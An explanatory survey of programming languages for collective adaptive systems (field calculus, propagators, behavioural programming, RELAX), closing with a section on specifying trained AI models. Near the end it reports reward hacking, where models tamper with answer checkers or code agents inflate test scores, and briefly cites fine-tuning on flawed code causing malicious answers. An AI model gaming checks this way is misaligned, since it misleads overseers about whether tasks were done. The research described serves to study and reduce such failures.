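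Daniel Coore's Growing Point Language builds on such waves, but its programs describe growing points instead of particles. A growing point moves through the material like the tip of a root. It marks the places it passes through, and signals from existing marks attract or repel it. A program a few paragraphs long can lay out the wiring of a chain of inverters, a simple electronic circuit. The compiler turns the program into one set of instructions for all the particles, with only about twenty internal states. Coore showed that, if the particles are dense enough, the language can produce the right connections for any network one can draw on a flat surface without crossing lines, though it doesn't guarantee an exact shape.

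Radhika Nagpal's language is based on origami. The programmer lists a sequence of folds, and a simulated sheet of particles folds itself into a shape such as a cup, even if some particles have failed.

Abelson, Beal and Sussman (2007), in a survey also called *Amorphous Computing*, acknowledge that most of this work had run only in simulation. They add that neither language has a clear way to maintain a finished pattern when the material changes. They also say that programmers can combine folds into larger designs but have no clear way to combine growing points. Other researchers had made patterns that repair themselves. The particles in such a pattern keep resending their messages and discard any information they have not received recently, so a line can re-form around a patch of dead particles.

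The survey also describes Proto, a language in which programmers treat the material as continuous and each particle represents the space around it. The same Proto program can track a target whether it runs on 20, 100 or 1,000 particles. Jacob Beal, one of Proto's designers, later helped develop a language with a more complete mathematical theory.

### A value for every device

That language is the field calculus, and writing programs in this style is called aggregate programming. A field assigns a value to every device in a network. For example, the temperatures that a thousand phones measure form a field, and so do their estimates of the distance to the nearest exit. A program takes fields as input and produces another field.

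*Resiliency with Aggregate Computing* (2016) explains that software can compile such a program into calculations and messages for individual devices. In each round, a device wakes up, reads its sensors and its neighbours' latest messages, runs the program once, sends the result to its neighbours and goes back to sleep. Devices do not have to run their rounds at the same time.

Viroli, Audrito and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation*, use a version that adds three special operators to ordinary functions:

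- **rep** gives a device memory. For example, rep(0){(x) => x + 1} starts from 0 and adds one in every round, so it counts rounds.
- **nbr** collects the neighbours' latest values for some expression. A device can then take the smallest value or the average.
- **if** splits the network in two. Devices where a condition is true compute one expression, the rest compute another, and neither group uses the other's values.

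Suppose a building has a phone in every room and some rooms are on fire. With "if", the phones in burning rooms can report an infinite distance to the exit while the others calculate their distances to it by communicating among themselves. The resulting routes avoid the fire, although the program contains no map of the building.

### Three devices in a row

The distances come from a calculation called a gradient. Some devices are sources, such as phones at the exits. If dᵢ is device i's estimate of its distance to the nearest source and eᵢₖ is the distance between neighbours i and k, then in each round

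- dᵢ = 0 if device i is a source;
- otherwise, dᵢ is the smallest value of dₖ + eᵢₖ among its neighbours k.

Take three devices in a row, A, B and C. A is the source, B is 10 metres from A, and C is 1 metre beyond B. A and C are too far apart to communicate. If all three run their rounds at the same moments, the estimates in metres are:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
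| 1 | 0 | 10 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

The estimates are now correct and stay the same from round to round. Then A's battery dies, and its last message expires:

| Rounds since A's failure | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 |

B can no longer use A's value, so it adds 1 to C's estimate of 11, which C had calculated from B's earlier estimate. Each estimate now depends only on the other, and both rise by an average of 1 metre per round because B and C are 1 metre apart.

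Suppose C can communicate with another source 500 metres away. C's estimate will reach 500 after about 490 rounds, or eight minutes at one round per second. If B and C were 10 centimetres apart, it would take about 80 minutes. Viroli and colleagues call this slow rise the rising value problem. Estimates that are too high fall to the correct value much faster, because a new source's value travels one step further in every round.

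### The self-stabilisation theorem

The estimates in this example eventually recover, and Viroli and colleagues prove that the same is true of a large class of programs. They call a program self-stabilising if, once the network's connections and all sensor readings stop changing, every device's result eventually stops changing too, and the final results depend only on those connections and readings. This must hold from any starting state and for any order in which the devices run their rounds, as long as every device keeps running them.

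The theorem states that every program in a certain fragment of the field calculus is self-stabilising, as long as the built-in operations it uses are. The fragment includes all programs without rep, and programs that use rep in one of three ways:

- The stored value moves closer to a target in every round. One example is taking the average of the old value and the current sensor reading.
- Each device uses only values from neighbours that are lower than itself on some scale, such as distance from a collection point. No value can then depend on itself.
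- Each device increases its neighbours' values and takes the smallest, as in the gradient.

Some of these patterns also require that values cannot rise or fall forever. This rules out a gradient with no upper limit, because if every source disappeared, the correct value would be infinite and the estimates would rise forever. If the program caps estimates at 1,000 metres, they stop rising there.

One simple way to find the highest temperature in a network is for each device to repeatedly store the maximum of its own reading and its neighbours' stored values. This method falls outside the fragment. After a fire goes out, the devices keep passing the old maximum to each other, so the network reports it indefinitely.

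The theorem is useful because the fragment is closed under composition. A program that combines functions from the fragment is also in the fragment, so programmers don't have to prove self-stabilisation for each new program. They can also replace one function with another that settles on the same results, and the program's final output will not change.

But a self-stabilising program can still settle on the wrong results. The first distance function that Viroli and colleagues print seems to contain a mistake. It checks whether a device is a source only after the rep expression, so a source displays 0 but never sends that 0 to its neighbours. All the other devices start at infinity and stay there, so the program stabilises but can't be used to find an exit. The paper later introduces a general operator for spreading information, which does send the 0.

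### When the surroundings keep changing

The theorem also gives no guarantee about results while devices are moving, and in many applications they rarely stop. Viroli and colleagues therefore use simulations to choose between functions that provably settle on the same results. In one set of tests, 100 devices moved around an area of 200 by 20 metres. The plain gradient had the lowest average error when the devices only drifted, but it recovered slowly when the source switched to a different device. A version that raises outdated estimates faster was the quickest to adapt to the switch but did poorly with drifting devices.

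They also simulated 300 people with phones in the Italian city of Cesena. In one scenario, the phones counted the audience at each of two festival acts, and in another they showed people the way out of a danger zone. The researchers compared two methods of adding up values across the network. In the usual method, each phone sends its subtotal to one neighbour, while the alternative splits the subtotal among several. The alternative was much worse at counting audiences, but after a slow start it improved the evacuation directions. Nobody could have predicted either result from a proof that both methods eventually give the same total.

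The evacuation test measured how accurate the directions were. It could not show whether following them would get people out faster, because the simulated people ignored the directions and walked to the nearest point outside the zone.

*Stability and Resilience of Distributed Information Spreading in Aggregate Computing* (Mo, Dasgupta and Beal, 2021) proves results about the gradient and similar calculations in networks that keep changing. It starts from a known remedy for the rising value problem, in which a device raises its estimate by a fixed amount each round unless the estimate exactly matches the value calculated from its neighbours. When devices keep moving, exact matches almost never happen, so estimates repeatedly climb to a preset limit and fall back, however small the movements are.

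Mo and colleagues instead accept any match within a tolerance D. If D is large enough compared with the disturbances, the error eventually stays below a bound that depends on the size of the largest disturbance and the network's diameter. A larger D makes the estimates more robust but slows their recovery after a source disappears. A moving crowd needs this kind of guarantee, but the result covers only one building block. Analysing combinations of blocks, including those with feedback, remains a long-term goal.

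Some useful programs are not meant to settle. For example, devices that flash in unison keep changing, so they cannot satisfy this definition of self-stabilisation even when they work perfectly.

### Two robots in a library

The largest tests of these languages have been simulations. *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (Audrito, Basso and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few systems to run on physical robots. When a student at a university library asks for a book, the robots elect one of the group to drive to the right shelf. The election is self-stabilising, so if the chosen robot's battery runs down, another takes over. The team simulated up to ten robots and tested two real ones, which communicated through an ordinary Wi-Fi router.

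In one simulation, a robot drove out of radio range and split a group of five into two. Each group could still start tasks, and two robots worked on the same one. When contact returned, the program detected the conflict and stopped one of them. Self-stabilisation provides the liveness property that the robots eventually agree on who does each task, once the network is connected and steady. The safety property that two robots never do the same task failed during the split. No program could guarantee this safety property if each group must be free to start any task without hearing from the other. Duplicate work does little harm in a library, but it could be dangerous if the task were giving a patient a dose of medicine.

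The election's outcome also depends on the score the programmer chose to minimise. Each robot's score is its distance from the book multiplied by the fraction of its battery that is empty, and the robot with the lowest score wins. A fully charged robot scores 0 at any distance, so when two robots are fully charged, the nearer one has no advantage. The election can therefore work exactly as proved and still send the robot from the far end of the building.

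Audrito, Bortoluzzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lambdas at the Far Edge* a demonstration at Turin Airport, where two robots searched a small area for debris that could damage aircraft and found a few pieces. Up to eight robots did the same job in simulation. The program used the exchange calculus, a more general successor to the field calculus that handles all communication with one operator. The researchers caution that programmers can still write programs in the language that do not tolerate faults. The guarantees apply only to restricted parts of the language.

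These demonstrations show that aggregate programs can control real machines despite delays and failures. They involved far fewer devices than the million to trillion particles envisaged for amorphous computing. The theorem covers networks of any size, but engineers would still need evidence about how fast a large network recovers and how it behaves while it recovers.

### Messages addressed by description

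Field-calculus devices send their results to all their neighbours. In AbC, short for attribute-based communication, a sender instead describes who should receive a message. Abd Alrahman, De Nicola and Loreti (2017), in *Programming the Interactions of Collective Adaptive Systems by Relying on Attribute-based Communication*, give each component a set of attributes, such as its role or battery level. The two basic actions are:

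- (E)@Π, which sends the values E to every component whose attributes satisfy the condition Π;
- Π(x), which waits for a message that satisfies Π, along with its sender, and stores the contents in x.

For example, a rescue robot could ask for medical help with

("help", this.place)@(role = "medic" ∧ busy = false)

and a medical robot could wait for requests from its own team with

(x = "help" ∧ team = this.team)(x, y)

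"this" marks an attribute of the robot running the code. The receiver accepts the message only if it is a medic, is not busy, and has the sender on its team. y then holds the place where help is needed. Robots can join, leave or change roles without anyone updating a list of addresses.

The sender does not wait for an answer, and a component that fails either condition discards the message. If every medic is busy, the request for help is lost and the sender gets no warning. Programmers who need an acknowledgement have to code it themselves.

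AbC also leaves more work to the programmer than the field calculus does, because its programs describe what each component does rather than what the group should achieve. Abd Alrahman and colleagues give the example of colouring a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour, as when assigning radio frequencies to masts. In each round, every component without a final colour picks the lowest-numbered colour that no neighbour has taken as final, and sends its neighbours a "try" message. It keeps the colour if no neighbour with a higher identity number has tried the same one.

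Suppose components 1, 2 and 3 are in a row. All three first try colour 0. Component 3 keeps it, but 1 and 2 give it up because each has a higher-numbered neighbour trying the same colour. In the next round, component 2 tries colour 1 and component 1 tries colour 0 again. Neither conflicts with a neighbour, so the final colours are 0, 1, 0. The program never states that neighbours must differ, so somebody has to prove that this follows from the rules. Such a proof is possible because AbC has an exact mathematical meaning, but the language does not supply one.

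The related languages SCEL and CARMA also form groups by conditions on attributes. SCEL gives each component a store of knowledge and policies that control its actions. CARMA adds probabilities and the rates at which actions happen, so analysts can estimate quantities such as how long a bike-share user will wait for a bicycle.

### Traders who follow their own rules

Programs in all these languages assume that somebody controls what the components do. A stock exchange can set the rules for processing orders, but it does not control what its traders order. In *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) discuss how to specify and analyse such a system. They propose a research programme and deliberately do not commit to a language, so they have no verified market model. They explain which properties might be provable and why the rest are hard to prove.

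Most electronic markets process orders one at a time as they arrive. When news breaks, the fastest traders can buy at an outdated price before the seller has time to withdraw the offer, which is known as sniping. A market can instead collect orders for a short interval and process them together in a batch auction, so that being a millisecond faster matters less. Inverso and colleagues divide the properties of markets into four classes:

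- Core properties follow directly from the market's rules. For example, after the market has processed the relevant orders, the highest remaining offer to buy must be below the lowest remaining offer to sell.
- Strategic properties, such as how much sniping occurs, depend on how traders exploit the rules.
- Market-quality properties, such as stability and the gap between buying and selling prices, depend on the rules and on everyone's behaviour together.
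- Observed regularities come from historical data. One is that an order's effect on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as much.

Core properties are the best candidates for proof, because the exchange controls everything they depend on. If its software enforces the rule about remaining offers, no trader can break it. A proof of stability would need assumptions about what traders do, and they may change their strategies when the rules change. A companion paper, *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026), makes the same division for markets in which AI agents trade, separating the desirable properties that designers can build into the market from those that depend on how the agents behave.

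Even with fixed strategies, the number of cases grows quickly. If three traders each carry out four actions in a fixed order, the actions can interleave in 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650 ways. With four traders and five actions each, there are 20!/(5!)⁴, or about 11.7 billion. Real markets have far more traders, who can join or leave at any time and choose between different actions.

Analysts can reduce the work by reasoning about whole sets of possible histories at once. But Inverso and colleagues report that verifying even simplified ant colonies can become infeasible after a few steps in which every ant may act. For flocks of birds, researchers tailored a general-purpose solver to their model's structure and extended simulated runs to a few hundred steps, though these runs do not cover every possible flock.

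Simulation remains the most common method for studying collective behaviour, though it covers only a small sample of the possible histories. Inverso and colleagues suggest combining it with exhaustive checks of small systems. For example, an exchange could check every possible history of a market with three traders, then simulate a market with thousands. The small check could find a flaw in the matching rules that random simulation would probably miss. It could not reveal a crash that happens only when hundreds of traders sell at once. The simulation could reveal such a crash, but only if its traders panicked as real traders do.

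## Programming languages for behaviour that will change

If an exchange discovers how its market could crash, it will want to change the market's rules without rewriting all its software. Several programming techniques make such changes easier. Extensible generic operations let old code work on new kinds of data, and propagators let it use new sources of information. Behavioural programming lets people add or forbid behaviour without editing existing code. The RELAX language instead allows a system to fall short of some requirements when conditions are bad.

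### New meanings for addition and multiplication

A generic operation uses different procedures for different kinds of data. In most languages, for example, + adds whole numbers one way and decimals another. A generic operation is extensible if programmers can supply procedures for kinds of data that the language's designers never considered. Each piece of data carries a tag identifying its kind, and the computer uses the tags to choose a procedure.

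Sussman recommends building systems on such operations because each extension also extends programs that people wrote earlier. For example, a program might calculate the distance an object falls as ½gt². If somebody extends arithmetic to symbols, the same program can take the symbols g and t and return the formula, so its author can check that it is the intended one. Another extension covers numbers of the form a + bε, where ε² counts as 0. With this extension, a program written only to square numbers also calculates derivatives. Squaring 3 + ε gives 9 + 6ε, and 6 is the rate at which x² grows when x is 3.

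Such extensions can break old code that relies on ab = ba. Suppose a program calculates a² − b² as (a + b)(a − b), which saves a multiplication. Multiplying out the brackets gives a² − ab + ba − b², so the shortcut is right only if ab = ba. Let a be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and b the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both a² and b² are the zero matrix, so a² − b² is too, but the program returns the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1). It gives no error message because every step is a legal matrix operation.

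Testing the program on symbols might not reveal the bug, because software that simplifies formulas usually treats symbols as ordinary numbers. It would cancel ab against ba and display a² − b².

Sussman warns of "whole new classes of bugs". Stating which rules of arithmetic a program needs helps to prevent them, but a proof that the program is correct for the original types holds only if extensions don't change the old procedures. For example, redefining addition for whole numbers can break any program that adds them.

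This is by far the most widely used of the four techniques. C++, Python, Julia and Haskell all let programmers define arithmetic for new types. Their compilers or interpreters check that a suitable procedure exists, but they generally don't check that it obeys laws such as ab = ba. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, avoids part of the problem by using * for entry-by-entry multiplication of arrays, which obeys that law, and a separate symbol for matrix multiplication.

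### Measuring a building twice

In most languages, a variable gets its value from one source at a time. Radul and Sussman (2009), in *The Art of the Propagator*, let several sources contribute to the same value. They store values in cells and connect the cells with propagators, which are small procedures that read some cells and add their results to others. A cell can hold partial information, such as an upper and a lower limit, and merges anything new with what it already holds.

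Their example is the old puzzle of finding a building's height with a barometer. They use two rough methods:

- Drop the barometer off the roof. It falls for 2.9 to 3.1 seconds, and gravity is between 9.789 and 9.832 metres per second squared. The formula h = ½gt² gives a height of 41.163 to 47.243 metres.
- Compare shadows. The barometer is 0.30 to 0.32 metres tall and casts a shadow of 0.36 to 0.37 metres, while the building's shadow is 54.9 to 55.1 metres long. The ratio gives a height of 44.514 to 48.978 metres.

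The true height must lie in both intervals, so the cell stores their overlap, 44.514 to 47.243 metres. The lower limit comes from the shadow measurement and the upper limit from the fall measurement.

Radul and Sussman pair each multiplication with the matching divisions, so information also flows backwards. The better estimate of the height narrows the fall time to between 3.009 and 3.1 seconds. The programmer does not have to decide in advance which quantities are inputs and which are results.

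One can prove that no cell excludes the true value if the measurements and formulas are right. This is because interval arithmetic keeps every possible result, and a number that lies in two intervals also lies in their overlap. An engineer can therefore add a third method of measurement without redoing the proof for the first two. *Propagators and Solvers for the Algebra of Modular Systems* (2016) proves that propagators in a logic-based system similarly never lose a valid solution.

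This guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the formulas. For example, the formula h = ½gt² ignores air resistance, which prolongs the fall and makes the estimated height too high. The guarantee also does not ensure that the network finishes. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the network includes the rule x = x/2, a network using exact arithmetic will halve the upper limit of x forever without reaching 0.

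### Finding the culprit

Suppose the superintendent says that the building is exactly 45 metres tall, which fits both measurements. Somebody then calculates from the air pressure on the ground and on the roof that the height is between 46 and 50 metres. No number satisfies both claims, so the simplest version of the network stops with an error.

A more advanced version stores each value with the premises it depends on. It reports that the contradiction comes from the superintendent's figure and the pressure reading, so the user can leave the shadow and fall measurements out of the search for the error. Those earlier measurements are compatible with either premise, so the system cannot determine which of the two is wrong. The user can set one premise aside and see what follows. The height is between 46 and 47.243 metres without the superintendent's figure, and 45 metres without the pressure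 reading. The network keeps both conclusions, so the user can switch between them.

These records sometimes include a premise that made no difference. In one query about the barometer's height, the network listed the fall time as a premise, although the superintendent's figure and the shadows were enough. Somebody looking for a faulty measurement could waste time checking the wrong one. Withdrawing a premise also breaks the rule that cells only gain information, so Radul and Sussman's program has to rerun all its propagators.

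The same records can speed up a search. In dependency-directed backtracking, the program treats each guess as a premise. When it reaches a contradiction, it withdraws one of the guesses responsible and records which guesses cannot go together. Radul and Sussman use a puzzle about five people who live on different floors of a five-storey building. One clue is that Fletcher and Cooper do not live on adjacent floors. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign a floor to each person. If the program puts Fletcher on the fourth floor and Cooper on the third, they break this rule wherever the other three live, so a single failure rules out 5³ = 125 assignments.

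The network solved the puzzle after 63 dead ends, while a simple search would examine 582 assignments. The ratio of these figures does not measure relative speed, because they count different things and keeping the records also takes work. On harder problems, the search can still take exponential time.

Modern constraint solvers, which companies use for tasks such as scheduling, also narrow possible values and learn from conflicts. But propagators remain experimental as a general way to write programs. *Propagation Networks* (Radul, 2009) proposed them as a new foundation for computing. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* (2026) includes notes from a researcher who was still building prototypes in March 2026 and found simple propagators surprisingly expressive but less powerful than a full solver.

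### Hot and cold water

Behavioural programming builds a program from independent scenarios, each of which usually represents one requirement. Harel, Marron and Weiss (2012), in *Behavioral Programming*, explain how the scenarios run together. At each step, every scenario declares three sets of events:

- events it requests;
- events it waits for, meaning that it will react if they happen but does not request them;
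- events it blocks.

The program then selects an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. Scenarios that requested or waited for this event move on to their next declaration, and the others stay where they are.

Suppose a program fills a bath using two scenarios, one that requests a little hot water three times and another that requests a little cold water three times. If the program may select any permitted event, the six pours can happen in 20 orders. *What Petri Net Obliges Us to Say* (2022) describes this freedom as an advantage, because conventional languages tend to make programmers fix an order even when no requirement calls for one.

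Suppose users then complain that the temperature varies too much. The programmer adds a third scenario, which waits for hot water while blocking cold, then waits for cold while blocking hot, and repeats:

| Step | Requested | Blocked | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hot, cold | Cold | Hot |
| 2 | Hot, cold | Hot | Cold |
| 3 | Hot, cold | Cold | Hot |
| 4 | Hot, cold | Hot | Cold |
| 5 | Hot, cold | Cold | Hot |
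| 6 | Cold | Hot | Cold |

Hot and cold water now alternate, and the programmer has not touched the first two scenarios.

*From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz, 2026) gives a looser rule for the same system that forbids only two hot pours in a row. Under this rule the program can get stuck, which is easy to miss. If all three cold pours happen first, followed by a hot one, the scenario that enforces the rule blocks hot water until another event occurs. No scenario has another event left to request, so the program stops with two hot pours missing. Of the program's eight possible runs under this rule, four get stuck. Each scenario does what its author intended, and the fault appears only when they run together.

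### Finding conflicts between scenarios

Harel and colleagues use a model checker called BPmc to look for such problems. It keeps the number of states manageable by treating everything a scenario does between two declarations as a single step. It can search for states that violate a safety property or cycles that violate a liveness property.

They tested it on a program that plays noughts and crosses. BPmc found a game in which the opponent held two corners on the left side of the board. The program lost because it took a free corner, its default preference, instead of the square between them. The programmer can use this sequence of moves directly to write a new scenario that prevents the loss. When two scenarios request different moves, such as one that would win and one that would stop the opponent from winning, the programmer can give one scenario priority. In *The Quest for Runware*,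 Harel and Marron expect that people will still have to step in when requirements cannot be reconciled or leave large gaps.

A scenario can even conflict with itself. Harel and colleagues describe a rule that should speed up a drone's back rotor or slow down its front one when the drone's nose is too high. As printed, the rule also blocks both changes, presumably by mistake, so it could never correct the drone's angle.

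If a new scenario only waits for and blocks events, and the program may select any permitted event, adding the scenario can only remove behaviours. Safety properties already proved still hold, but liveness properties may not, as the unfinished bath shows. A scenario that requests events can add behaviours, so engineers have to check the safety properties again.

When events have priorities, blocking some of them can produce new behaviour. In Harel and colleagues' Java version, hot water has priority, so without the alternating scenario the program pours hot water three times and then cold three times. The alternating scenario only blocks events, but adding it makes the program pour cold water after the first hot pour, which it never did before.

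*Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (2024) presents a way to state liveness requirements in behavioral programs, meaning requirements that something eventually happens. In its railway crossing example, one scenario keeps trains out until the barrier is down, and another keeps the barrier down until the train has left. Both scenarios allow the barrier to stay down forever, so the program needs a separate requirement that it eventually rises.

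Another weakness is that if one scenario gets into an endless loop, the others wait forever for its next declaration. Harel and colleagues suggest dividing large programs into groups of scenarios that communicate by messages, so that fewer have to wait for each other.

Researchers have implemented behavioural programming in several common languages and used it for a building's connected devices and a small satellite, but it is far from mainstream. It can also be used to test software written in other ways. In *From Stories to Bugs*, Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss (2026) wrote scenarios for the customers of an online shop and ran them in different orders. A shipping-fee bug appeared in 3.6% of ordinary repetitions, but in 41.2% when their software favoured orders in which the customers' actions overlapped. They also generated scenarios automatically from the published interfaces of four web services.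 These scenarios exposed all 11 kinds of fault in the study, while one established testing tool found two kinds and another found none.

### Scenarios written by language models

Adding a small scenario to a working program seems a good task for a language model, because neither the model nor a reviewer has to rewrite the rest. Berzack and Katz (2025), in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, built a Connect4-playing program this way. They first had to explain behavioural programming to the models, because there is little about it online. The models then wrote one scenario at a time, and a person inspected each. Early on, a model mistakenly made the scenario for the human player work out where a disc would land, which another scenario was meant to do.

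The finished program beat three existing Connect4 programs. Berzack and Katz also proved that it follows the rules and that it always wins after certain fixed openings. They did not prove that it wins from the start, although the first player can always win with perfect play.

Ashrov and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to add a strategy to an existing program for Taki, a card game similar to Uno. The program's own scenarios block illegal moves, while the model's scenarios request legal moves that fit the strategy. A bad strategy can therefore lose games, but it cannot lead to an illegal move as long as the blocking scenarios are correct. As in chess, legal play is separate from good play, so engineers can prove that play is legal and keep changing the strategy.

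The model's strategy won 64.9% of 10,000 games against an opponent that played random legal moves. It also ran for 40,000 games without an error or a deadlock. In most of those games, one or both players had an extra scenario written by the researchers. Ashrov and colleagues stress that these simulations are not a proof. The researchers tested only one generated strategy of this kind, in a game where no outside event can interrupt a player's turn.

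### Requirements that bend

The techniques described so far change programs, and people still decide what counts as acceptable. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) changes the requirements instead. It is a language for systems that adapt while running, used to mark which requirements they may temporarily miss. The alternative of listing every possible problem and a response to it would cover only problems that somebody had foreseen.

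Their example is an office that keeps the contact lists on Alice's phones and computer the same. The original requirement is that the office starts synchronising the devices when she enters the room and repeats this every 30 minutes. In RELAX, it becomes roughly this:

- Synchronisation SHALL start AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER Alice arrives, then recur at intervals AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 30 minutes.
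- ENV, the relevant facts about the world: where Alice is and how often the devices synchronise.
- MON, what the system can observe: motion sensors and network sensors.
- REL, how the observations reveal the facts: the motion sensors show where Alice is, and the network sensors show the interval.

A fourth label, DEP, lists effects on other requirements. REL contains domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's sense. Writing them down raises questions, such as whether a motion sensor might mistake a cleaner for Alice.

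The system may now sacrifice punctuality. If the network is down or a more important task needs it, synchronisation can start late or happen less often. Whittle and colleagues define how late is acceptable with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For "as early as possible", the degree is 1 when there is no delay and falls steadily as the delay grows. They do not fix the exact curve, but an engineer might choose

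m(d) = 10/(10 + d)

where d is the delay in minutes. A delay of 10 minutes then scores 0.5 and one of 90 minutes scores 0.1. These are not probabilities, but measures of how well each delay fits the description "early".

The score never reaches 0. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement technically allows any delay, so even starting a week late, which scores about 0.001, does not violate it. The formula ranks behaviours exactly but no longer separates acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones. An engineer who wants a pass or fail result has to add a cut-off, which turns the requirement back into an ordinary time limit. With this curve, requiring a score of at least 0.2 means a delay of at most 40 minutes.

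Engineers can still prove that a system meets the requirements they choose not to relax, which Whittle and colleagues call invariants. In their method, engineers first ask whether a requirement must always hold, as safety requirements typically must. The people who commissioned the system supply the answer, which can be hard to get right.

In the larger RELAX example, a smart home looks after Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. Her fridge is allowed to identify fewer food packages when the home needs resources for an emergency, which seems reasonable even though it makes her diet plan less accurate. The example also relaxes the requirement that Mary drink enough, and adds that she must reach the minimum "eventually". In temporal logic, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a system could wait a month and still satisfy this. A daily minimum with a fixed deadline would protect her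 better, and RELAX has operators for writing one.

Whittle and colleagues worked from a written description of the home and did not build or test one. Their example shows that engineers can express such requirements, but not that the resulting systems adapt well. Their longer journal version from 2010 has about 200 citations, which shows interest among researchers but is weak evidence of use in industry.

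## Specifying the behaviour of trained AI models

RELAX assumes that engineers can list a system's requirements before they decide which ones to relax. Developers of a language model cannot make such a list, because people use the same model for tasks as different as translating a poem, planning a holiday and repairing a program. This range of tasks makes the model a flexible system. Its behaviour comes from data and feedback rather than from instructions that a programmer writes for each task.

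The program that trains the model is short and exact by comparison. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about 600 lines of code. It repeatedly takes pieces of text and adjusts the model's 124 million parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average value of

−log p(next word | preceding words)

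where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. An engineer could prove that the program calculates this correctly, but the proof would reveal very little about the model's behaviour. The same code trained on records of chess games produces a model that writes chess moves.

So the 600 lines are far from a complete description of the model. To reproduce it, one would also need the training text, which runs to trillions of words for a large model, and the random numbers used in training. Researchers can often predict the average of the formula from the amount of text and computing power, much as one can use the gas law to predict pressure without tracking molecules. But the average does not show whether the model will invent a court case when a lawyer asks for a precedent.

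### Models as complex adaptive systems

In a 2023 essay, *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that deep learning systems are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems and economies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neural network has a huge number of simple interacting units, and training adjusts them all together without giving any of them a fixed job.
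2. In other systems of this kind, interventions often have effects that nobody intended.
3. The usual engineering methods, such as reliable parts, separate modules and spare copies, do not prevent such effects.
4. So developers should expect neural networks to be hard to control, even if they apply those methods well.

In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) makes the same claim and extends it to the societies that use AI. Hendrycks infers that studying components one at a time is not enough, and that we should expect interventions to have side effects. On this view, AI safety cannot be solved once and for all.

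Some direct evidence for the second step comes from neural networks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time when asked a selection of questions unrelated to code.

The comparison with ecosystems is weaker in other respects. Unlike a forest, a model can be rerun. Developers can copy it, give it the same input a million times, undo a change that went wrong and read every number inside it. A finished model's parameters also normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from use as an immune system does. A system can also be unpredictable in detail but controllable in the respects that matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained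 very worried about future ones.

Some interventions work as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods greatly reduced the failures without much loss of general ability, and they also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Steinhardt's pessimism. But people had already identified all ten failures and built public tests for them.

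### Describing a task and checking the result

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish statement specifications, which describe what a task should accomplish, from solution specifications, which describe how to check a result. For a radio, the circuit diagram is the statement specification, and the expected voltages at various points are the solution specification.

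They offer "solve x³ − x = 0" as a task in which one sentence both states the problem and provides a way to check the answer, since anyone can substitute an answer back into the equation. But substitution doesn't show whether an answer is complete. It confirms that 1 is a solution without revealing that someone who answers only "1" has missed 0 and −1.

Requests to language models are usually much vaguer. In one of Stoica and colleagues' examples, a user wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California to Paris, Texas, but doesn't mention the states or driving. The model gives the flight time from Italy to France. Ordinary software has the same intent gap, and the remedies are similar. The model can ask which cities the user means, or state its assumptions so that the user can correct them.

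A partial check can still prevent an embarrassing failure. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot once agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. A rule that no offer may fall below a set price would have stopped this, without anyone having to define good customer service. But for a model that has to handle almost any request, developers have neither a full statement of the task nor a full way to check the results, so they rely on examples, reward signals and written documents.

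### Examples and rewards

Developers can train a model to imitate transcripts of good behaviour, but many different rules can fit the same examples. The earlier loan rule has 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If examples settle 1,000 of them, 24 remain open, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit every example. Which one the model learns depends on how it tends to generalise from such data, which the examples do not specify.

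Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual training on examples. They found that two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

In training with a reward signal, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stoica and colleagues call a reward model a weak form of solution specification, because it helps pick the answer most likely to be correct. The developer can train the model by scoring answers without knowing how to produce them, which is a great advantage in chess or mathematics.

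The weakness is that a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* describes a small test environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. Researchers can check the answer separately, so they can count how often the model passes without solving the puzzle. For most real tasks, that separate check is impractical or impossible. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes the same problem in agents that repeatedly revise a program to raise its score on a test that is easy to run. The score can rise while the program's performance under realistic conditions stays the same or gets worse.

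### Setting written principles against each other

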